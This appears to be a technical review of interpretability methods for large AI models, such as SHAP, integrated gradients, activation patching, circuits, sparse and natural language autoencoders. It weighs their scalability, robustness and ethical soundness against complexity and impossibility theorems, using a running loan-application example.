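# Scalability, robustness and ethical soundness of interpretability methods for large AI systems

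## Interpretability methods and the three requirements

Interpretability is the study of why AI systems produce the outputs they do. An interpretability method is a procedure for explaining either a single output or what some internal part of a model does. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli et al., 2025) traces the wish for such explanations back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a component that explained its advice. People wrote MYCIN's rules, whereas developers of a neural network design a training process that sets millions or billions of numbers, called parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

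Sharkey and colleagues describe three threads of research, which arose roughly one after another. Researchers began with models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. When large image-recognition networks arrived in the 2010s, many turned to explaining individual decisions of models that nobody could read. More recently, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have looked for the internal mechanisms a network uses to handle a whole class of problems.

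Interpretability methods need to be scalable, robust and ethically sound if people are to rely on them for the largest current models. A method is scalable if it still works as models grow, robust if trivial changes do not disrupt its explanations, and ethically sound if it does not mislead or harm people. Exact definitions come after the methods below.

### How a language model produces an output

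Suppose a bank feeds a language model the text of a loan application, followed by the words "The application is", and the model continues with "rejected". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's list separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

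$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $f$ that of the feed-forward block. Since every layer adds to what is already there, researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's list into one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, "rejected" comes out on top.

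A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers per token in the residual stream at each layer. A 500-token application therefore produces about 4.6 million of these activations, none of them labeled. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models share the same general design, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

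### Attribution

Attribution methods take a model and one input and return a score for each part of the input. For the rejected application, each word or field, such as income or length of employment, gets a score.

The cheapest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. Around a particular image $I_0$ they approximated the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ by a straight line:

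$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The method ranks each pixel by the size of its entry in $w$, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the entries. For text, researchers take the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens.

A gradient can miss a cause completely. Imagine a rejection score that climbs with the applicant's debt until it hits its ceiling. For someone far past that point, a little more or less debt changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although debt is the whole reason for the rejection. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the bare mathematical case: a function that equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients,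 adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, where the plain gradient takes one, and someone has to choose the baseline. A black image is a natural choice for pictures, but it is much less obvious what a neutral loan application would look like.

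LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the input with random words deleted, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the real model's output on the altered copy $z$, $z'$ records which words remain in it, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of words in the explanation small. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. They describe the model only near this one input, but that can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words from the message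 headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players. In their notation, $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ stands for the output when the model has only the features in $S$. The share of feature $i$ is

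$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

A feature's share is the weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature is added to each possible combination of the others. Suppose the probability of "rejected" is 0.2 with no information, 0.5 with only the low income, 0.3 with only the short employment, and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its share is 0.45. Employment gets 0.25 by the same calculation, and the two shares make up the full rise of 0.7. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scheme satisfies three reasonable-looking conditions: the shares and the starting value add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes it contribute more. But the number of combinations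 doubles with each extra feature, and 20 features make over a million. Practical versions, known as SHAP, therefore estimate the shares from a sample.

These methods can disagree even when they have good mathematical justifications. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley calculation splits the credit evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective, but an applicant given both would receive two different explanations of the same decision.

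### Methods that use the activations

A probe is trained on labelled activations and outputs a prediction. To find out whether the loan model represents the applicant's sex, a researcher would collect activations from many applications, label each one by sex, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new applications that never mention sex, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Rai and colleagues stress that probing finds only a correlation.

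Activation patching tests whether a model uses a chosen component by comparing two inputs and measuring the component's effect on the output. Rai and colleagues explain it as three runs. In the clean run, the prompt is "The capital city of France is", and the model answers "Paris". In the corrupt run, the prompt names Italy instead, and the model answers "Rome". In the third run, the researcher uses the French prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its value from the Italian run. If this makes "Rome" more likely, the component carried information that the answer needed. The reverse experiment inserts a French activation into the Italian run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore "Paris". For the bank's model, the two inputs could be applications that differ only in the stated income.

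Researchers repeat such interventions to look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a task. A well-known circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the answer "Mary" in GPT-2 small to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, however, backup heads copied it instead.

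Heads and neurons are convenient units, but they may be the wrong ones, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature here is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active at the same time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, the network stored additional features in directions that were not perpendicular, which caused some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks, and researchers still dispute it.

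If features overlap, a method has to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes in an activation $h$ and gives out a short list of active features from a large dictionary. It does so in two steps, which Rai and colleagues write as

$$f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. The list $f(h)$ has more entries than $h$, and training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(h)\rVert_1$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the activation, and the second pushes most entries to zero. On the loan application, a handful of entries might light up, perhaps one for unpaid debts and one for temporary work. The names are not part of what the SAE learns. A person or another language model has to supply them afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate each entry most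 strongly.

The newest family of methods describes activations in ordinary English, which takes the place of an SAE's learned dictionary (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models. The verbalizer takes in an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training the two together minimises the average of $\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2$. For the loan model, an NLA might return a paragraph about an applicant with irregular earnings.

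### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be easy to read and convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

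People therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. An improvement in users' decisions is also little proof of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

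There is some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on activation patching, but cautions that its sample was small. A correlation across models would also be little help to the judge, who has a single explanation to assess.

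NLA explanations can sound plausible even though training rewards only reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective forces the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. It is readable largely because they first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, whose style of short paragraphs under bold headings persisted. The fluency is therefore no evidence that the content is right, and the explanations sometimes mention details that the input does not contain. More training may not fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that prolonged training could lower the results on some tests of auditing, the search for hidden knowledge or faults in a model.

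Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### The three requirements

A method is **scalable** if the computation and human time it needs, its coverage and its faithfulness all remain acceptable as models grow. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and around 10 minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network. Ten minutes might be acceptable for explaining one disputed loan decision but too long if every decision has to be explained. Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or internals that the method accounts for, and a circuit for one sentence pattern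 covers very little. Human time also grows with an SAE's dictionary, because someone has to check the labels of its features.

A method is **robust** if small, irrelevant changes do not alter its explanation. For example, a method fails this test if the applicant writes "Rd" for "Road", the model rejects the application exactly as before, and the main reason in the explanation switches from income to employment. Martens and colleagues describe a failure that occurs even when the input is unchanged, in which two runs of approximate SHAP with different random seeds return different sets of important features. It can be difficult to decide whether a change is irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. If the model instead switched from one ground to another, a faithful explanation should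 change too. Researchers have several measures of stability, and all of them have this problem.

A method is **ethically sound** if developing and using it does not mislead, wrong or expose people. Martens and colleagues give examples of each failure from credit scoring. An explanation misleads if it cites stable employment when the model never used it. It wrongs an applicant if the bank tells her that a higher income would have changed the decision but hides that being a man would have too. Critics call this fairwashing, the use of an explanation to make an unfair system look fair. An explanation can also expose the bank's decision rule, for example by giving an exact income threshold, or reveal personal data. NLAs create a new form of this privacy risk, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they reveal a user's gender or occupation when a model can infer it from the context.

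It is harder to judge how much an explanation can be simplified and still be honest. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) calls it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description to raise trust when users cannot understand its limitations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in itself. On either view, ethical soundness depends on how a method is used as well as on its algorithm. For example, a rough SHAP chart may be harmless when an engineer uses it but may mislead an applicant who receives it in a letter.

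A method can meet one requirement without meeting another. Suppose a method tells every rejected applicant "your income was too low". It needs almost no computation, works for a model of any size, and is perfectly stable because its output never changes. It is also useless, and it deceives everyone who was rejected for another reason. Jacovi and Goldberg's criterion rules this method out only by also requiring that dissimilar decisions get dissimilar explanations. Gilpin and colleagues observe that any network can be completely explained by listing all its parameters and operations. Such a list is entirely faithful, but no applicant could use it. The bank that reports the applicant's income but conceals the influence of sex could do so with a fast, stable and accurate method, and without stating anything false in its letter.

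The one real link between the requirements is that failing to scale can make a method unethical, even if people use it the same way as before. Scalability includes staying faithful as models grow, and an unfaithful explanation misleads people who think it is faithful.

### The gap in size

Most of these methods were developed on models that are very small by today's standards. Gilpin and colleagues give about 50 million parameters for ResNet, a standard image classifier when the main attribution methods appeared. GPT-2 small, in which researchers found the Mary and John circuit, has about 124 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for public download in 2025, has about a trillion. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and 20,000 times as many as ResNet. Exact ratios are not available for the strongest models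 of 2026 because companies such as OpenAI have stopped disclosing their designs.

The computation an interpretability method needs can grow faster than the model's parameter count. GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads and GPT-2 small has 144, so patching every head in turn would take 64 times as many runs. Each run would also need roughly 1,400 times the computation, making the total about 90,000 times as large. Rai and colleagues describe an approximation that estimates the effect of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. People would still have to work out what the important heads do, as Wang and colleagues did for 26 heads.

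Researchers still use small models for good reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the same sentence task because success is easy to score and earlier findings are available for comparison. NLAs are the main exception to the pattern, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed them on Anthropic's own models up to Claude Opus 4.6, then in pre-release testing. NLAs are still hard to use at scale, however. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation, too many to explain each token of a long transcript.

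## What can be proved about the cost and stability of explanations

A theorem holds for every model that meets its assumptions, including models too large or too secret for outside researchers to test. But most proofs about explanations concern networks far simpler than a language model, so their value here depends on which assumptions a language model meets.

### Counting the work

For a 20-word text, the exact Shapley calculation takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 evaluations of the model, one for each combination of words. At a thousand evaluations per second, 20 words take about 17 minutes and 30 words take 12 days. For the 500-token loan application, the number of evaluations has 151 digits.

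Sampling lets the user choose how much computation to do instead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, estimated SHAP values for tabular data from 500 sampled combinations and 100 background examples. For images, they considered the number of pixel combinations too large to sample accurately, so they hid pixels in groups.

Searching for circuits can also require a very large number of tests. Patching the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs, but it can miss heads that can replace each other, like the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. Suppose two heads can each supply the name and the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are 1 for a working head and 0 for a disabled one. Disabling either head leaves the output at 1, so each looks irrelevant, but disabling both reduces it to 0. Researchers have to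 test pairs to catch such cases. There are 10,296 pairs among 144 heads and 49,995,000 among 10,000 heads, which is slightly more heads than GPT-3 has. There are about 167 billion groups of three among 10,000 heads. The Mary and John circuit had 26 heads, and there are roughly 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads from 144.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs. It is the approximation mentioned earlier that needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and it estimates the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with $a'$ as

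$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $m$ is the output of interest, such as the score for "Rome". The forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for all components, and the backward pass supplies all the derivatives. In return for this saving, the researcher accepts a straight-line approximation, which fails where the plain gradient fails, for instance when the output has already hit its ceiling. In the example with two heads, both scores are zero, and adding them up does not reveal the joint effect either.

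In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues write that existing tools for finding circuits rely on either inefficient search or inaccurate approximations. They instead treat the choice of connections as an optimisation problem.

### Questions that are hard for every algorithm

A better algorithm might avoid the counts above. Complexity theory can show that, for some questions, no algorithm will be fast in every case. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied it to models that take a list of yes/no features and return yes or no. They compared decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) and neural networks on four questions that a rejected applicant might ask:

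| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest say? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of answers guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
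| With these answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is "polynomial" if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. The same holds for coNP-complete problems, with counterexamples in place of solutions. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is thought to stay hard even for someone who can solve NP-complete problems instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions.

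Neural networks are the hardest model, or tied for hardest, on every question. But one of the questions, finding the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision, is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people regard as readable.

Barceló and colleagues also proved that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36. The proof limits the number of digits in the weights and relies on an unproved assumption about a hierarchy of complexity classes.

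The last row of the table applies to Shapley values if $f(S)$, the model's output when it has only the features in $S$, is defined as the average over all possible values of the missing features. Computing even one $f(S)$ exactly for a neural network is then a counting problem of this kind. In practice, 500 random completions give the approval rate to within about 4 or 5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. This is consistent with the theorem because that error is absolute. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small *relative* error for networks. If one completion in a billion leads to approval, 500 samples will almost certainly contain none and give an estimate of zero, but few applicants would care about the difference.

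Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits, treating single neurons as the components. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the model's output on its own. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete if it has to work for a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for all inputs. Finding a small set of neurons that changes the output when patched is also NP-hard. These problems remain hard in shallower networks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

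Finding a circuit that matches the model on one input, or on a set of known examples, is easier than finding one that matches it on all inputs. This may explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the model on their test data but fails on other inputs.

Some weaker kinds of explanation take little computation to find. One is a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one component that is known to be essential. The whole network reproduces its own output and an empty circuit does not, so removing the components in a fixed order must break the output at some step. Repeatedly halving the list of components finds such a step quickly.

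*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how many more checks a stronger guarantee can require. The halving method needs a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the number of components. The paper's algorithm for finding a circuit in which every component is essential may need a number that grows with the square of the number of components. For 10,000 components, halving takes about 14 checks, while the other algorithm may take as many as 100 million. However, the circuit found by halving may contain thousands of components that do nothing.

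Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of a popular automated method, which tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results can include idle components and vary with the settings of the analysis.

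These theorems apply only partly to language models. Transformers contain the kind of network that Adolfi and colleagues studied, so the hardness applies to a search over their neurons. But worst-case hardness requires only that no fast algorithm can handle some networks, and the proofs construct such networks deliberately, for instance by encoding a difficult graph problem in the weights. Training may never produce anything like them. Engineers also routinely solve large NP-complete problems with software for logical satisfiability, and the single-input circuit problems can be translated into that form. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make the search easy, but they leave open whether it becomes easier if a circuit only has to match the output approximately, which is all that most researchers ask. The theorems are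 a good reason to distrust a promise to find the smallest circuit in any model, but not to stop looking for useful circuits.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Knowing how a particular model works can reduce the computation needed to answer a hard question about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and set out to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block.

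The direct way to find the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives an exact figure, 99.92% on average. The researchers then found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

They used this knowledge to write shorter proofs. One shows that correct answers on sequences with at most three different numbers imply correct answers on the rest, so only those sequences need checking. This proof takes about 2^25 operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that use the whole mechanism take about 2^21 operations, roughly 67 million times fewer than the direct method, but guarantee only 70.2%.

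The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about everything it leaves unexplained. If the explanation accounts for most of the attention pattern, the proof sets the rest to the values that would lower accuracy most. An inaccurate explanation leaves more unexplained, so the guarantee is weaker. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found that they could prove higher accuracy when a model's attention pattern was closer to the simple rule in the explanation. The proven bound therefore measures faithfulness without depending on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

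The same worst-case reasoning is the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. The attention pattern is a product of several matrices, and the researchers could approximate each one with a small error. But when they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors mostly do not reinforce each other, but nobody had a short explanation of why. This problem arose within a single layer, and large language models have dozens of layers.

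Other premises also fail for language models, which contain feed-forward blocks and normalisation steps that these toy models lacked. More fundamentally, the toy task of naming the largest number has a correct answer for every input, but nobody has formally defined a correct decision on a loan application written in ordinary prose. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which might scale better but would no longer be proofs in the same sense.

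### Curvature and the stability of gradients

A gradient explanation changes quickly where the model's output surface bends sharply. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a bound. Let $h(x) = \nabla g(x)$ be the gradient explanation for the model's output $g$. The rate at which the gradient changes is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Adding up that rate along a path from the original input $x$ to an altered input $x'$ gives the total change in the explanation, so

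$$\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le H^{*} \cdot L$$

where $H^{*}$ is the largest size the Hessian can have and $L$ is the length of the path. If the surface is nearly flat, a small change to the input cannot move the explanation far.

Many networks have sharp bends because of their ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a rounded version named Softplus:

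$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta x}\bigr)$$

A smaller β gives the softplus function a rounder corner and a steadier gradient, because its second derivative never exceeds β/4. With β = 10, moving a softplus unit's input by 0.01 changes its slope by at most 0.025. With β = 1,000, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because the slope always lies between 0 and 1.

They also proved that the size of the weights limits the curvature of a fully connected network. They proposed two further remedies. One is weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small. The other adds a penalty on the size of the Hessian to the training objective. Computing the Hessian exactly would take a backward pass for every pixel, so they estimated its size from random directions. On a small image classifier, the three measures together gave the most stable explanations.

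These remedies change the model itself. This is a strength because a faithful explanation of a smoother model is more stable, whereas smoothing only the explanation could hide a change in the model's reasoning. However, the developer has to apply the remedies during training, so a bank that buys access to a finished language model cannot use them.

The bound on the Hessian is of little use for deep networks. The last term in its sum includes the product of the squared norms of all the layers' weight matrices. With 12 layers whose weight matrices each have norm 10, that term alone is on the order of 10^24. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, so it does not apply to transformers, which use attention.

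The more general inequality above applies to any smooth function, and many language models use smooth units in place of ReLU. But text changes in discrete steps. Replacing "Road" with "Rd" swaps one vector for another, and the path between them may be long. The bound has to allow for the curvature along that whole path, even though most points on it correspond to no text.

### Scores that cannot answer the question

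People may be unable to learn what they want to know even from a perfectly stable score. A rejected applicant who sees a positive score for income will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large family of methods, this inference can be no better than a guess.

The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their inventors presented such properties as advantages.

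A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline income be 0 and the applicant's income be 1. Completeness requires the score for income to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose two models both output 0 at income 0 and 0.5 at income 1, but at income 1 the first model's output is still rising, while the second's has already peaked and is falling. Income gets a score of 0.5 in both models because the score measures the total change in output from the baseline, not the slope at the applicant's income. The score therefore doesn't show that a small raise would help her with the first model and hurt her with the second.

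The general theorem needs two premises. Features must vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline outside the range in question. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Under these premises, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

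The two terms are the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the model behaves one way and when it behaves the other. If a rule is right at least 70% of the time for rising models, then it is right at most 30% of the time for some falling model, and guessing "rising" at random 70% of the time would do equally well.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that scores can mislead outside the worst case over all possible models. For a very simple family of polynomials, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

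Two methods still work despite the theorem. For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient correctly describes the effect on the output because it is the slope. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than the input, 5 evaluations give a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature moves the output by 1%. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

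Language models certainly form a rich class, but it is less clear that their inputs are continuous. The vectors that represent tokens are, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, such as an income field. It does not cover a word that is either kept or deleted, but then the user hardly needs a score, since running the model once more without the word gives the answer. The theorem also assumes that the user knows nothing about the model beyond its class and the score. An engineer who has studied the model may know enough to rule out the misleading cases, but the applicant does not.

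### When good advice has to jump

The applicant often mainly wants recourse, meaning information about what to change to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that recourse and stability can conflict. Their example is an automated check that accepts a profile photo only if there is enough contrast between the person and the background.

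In simplified form, let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, and let the contrast score be $x^2$. Suppose a user can change $x$ by at most 1 and needs to raise the score by at least 0.5. Only a brighter background works if $x$ is above 0.25, only a darker one works if $x$ is below −0.25, and either works in between. An attribution gives the direction as a single number, positive for "brighter" and negative for "darker". If this number must change without jumps as $x$ changes, it must be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. A user who follows the attribution at that point would change nothing, even though either direction would work.

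The general theorem covers any reasonable measure of what the user gains from changing the input, as long as the gain depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It assumes that some users do not have a satisfactory result but can reach one, and that there is enough room to change the input. Under these assumptions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method can both point every user who can reach a satisfactory result towards one and give attributions that change gradually with the input. The proof shows only that such models exist, but Fokkema and colleagues argue that they are common, because the conflict arises wherever users on one side need to move left, users on the other need to move right, and the two groups overlap.

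The problem does not arise for linear models, or for any other model whose set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves the set. Every rejected user then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves gradually as the user's data change. Neural networks rarely have a convex set of accepted inputs.

A more practical approach is to give people several options. A user whose photo has a grey background could be told that either a lighter or a darker background would work. Another user, with a slightly brighter background, would get one option fewer, which is a less arbitrary difference than opposite advice. Where only one piece of advice is possible, Fokkema and colleagues prioritise recourse over robustness.

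The theorem does not apply as it stands to a language model that reads applications as text, because there is no gradual path from one wording to another and no obvious measure of how much a person can change. But two similar applicants may still need different things for the smallest change that would get them approved, so honest advice to them will differ. A test that counts every such difference as instability will penalise good advice.

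### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Explanations can also change when a company trains the same model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another, with a different random seed, an equally good model that relies mainly on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so no ranking can be faithful to both and stay the same under retraining, and the only way to avoid the conflict is to declare the two features tied.

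The argument is a few lines long, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It assumes only that there are equally good models with opposite feature rankings. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties where features are interchangeable.

The premise is plausible for language models because the words in a text convey much of the same information. The remedy is impractical for frontier models because it would mean training one 25 times to explain a loan decision. The more detailed results, such as how strongly one feature comes to dominate, rely on assumptions about how decision trees split the data, so they do not apply to language models.

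The theorem also does not undermine explanations of a single fixed model. The applicant can get a faithful explanation of why the current model rejected her, even if the explanation would be different for next year's version. The result matters more to a regulator who audits a lender once and assumes that the findings will still hold after the next update. This theorem is different from the one on scores and guessing, which Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP does.

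### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits can be unstable as well. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a slightly different input may break the match. Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a proof over a continuous region. A circuit $C$ passes if

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else held at fixed values, and δ is the permitted difference. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. Existing verification software then searches for any input in the region on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that there is none, the circuit is certified. A second test lets the activations outside the circuit vary over all the values that inputs from the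 region can produce, instead of fixing them.

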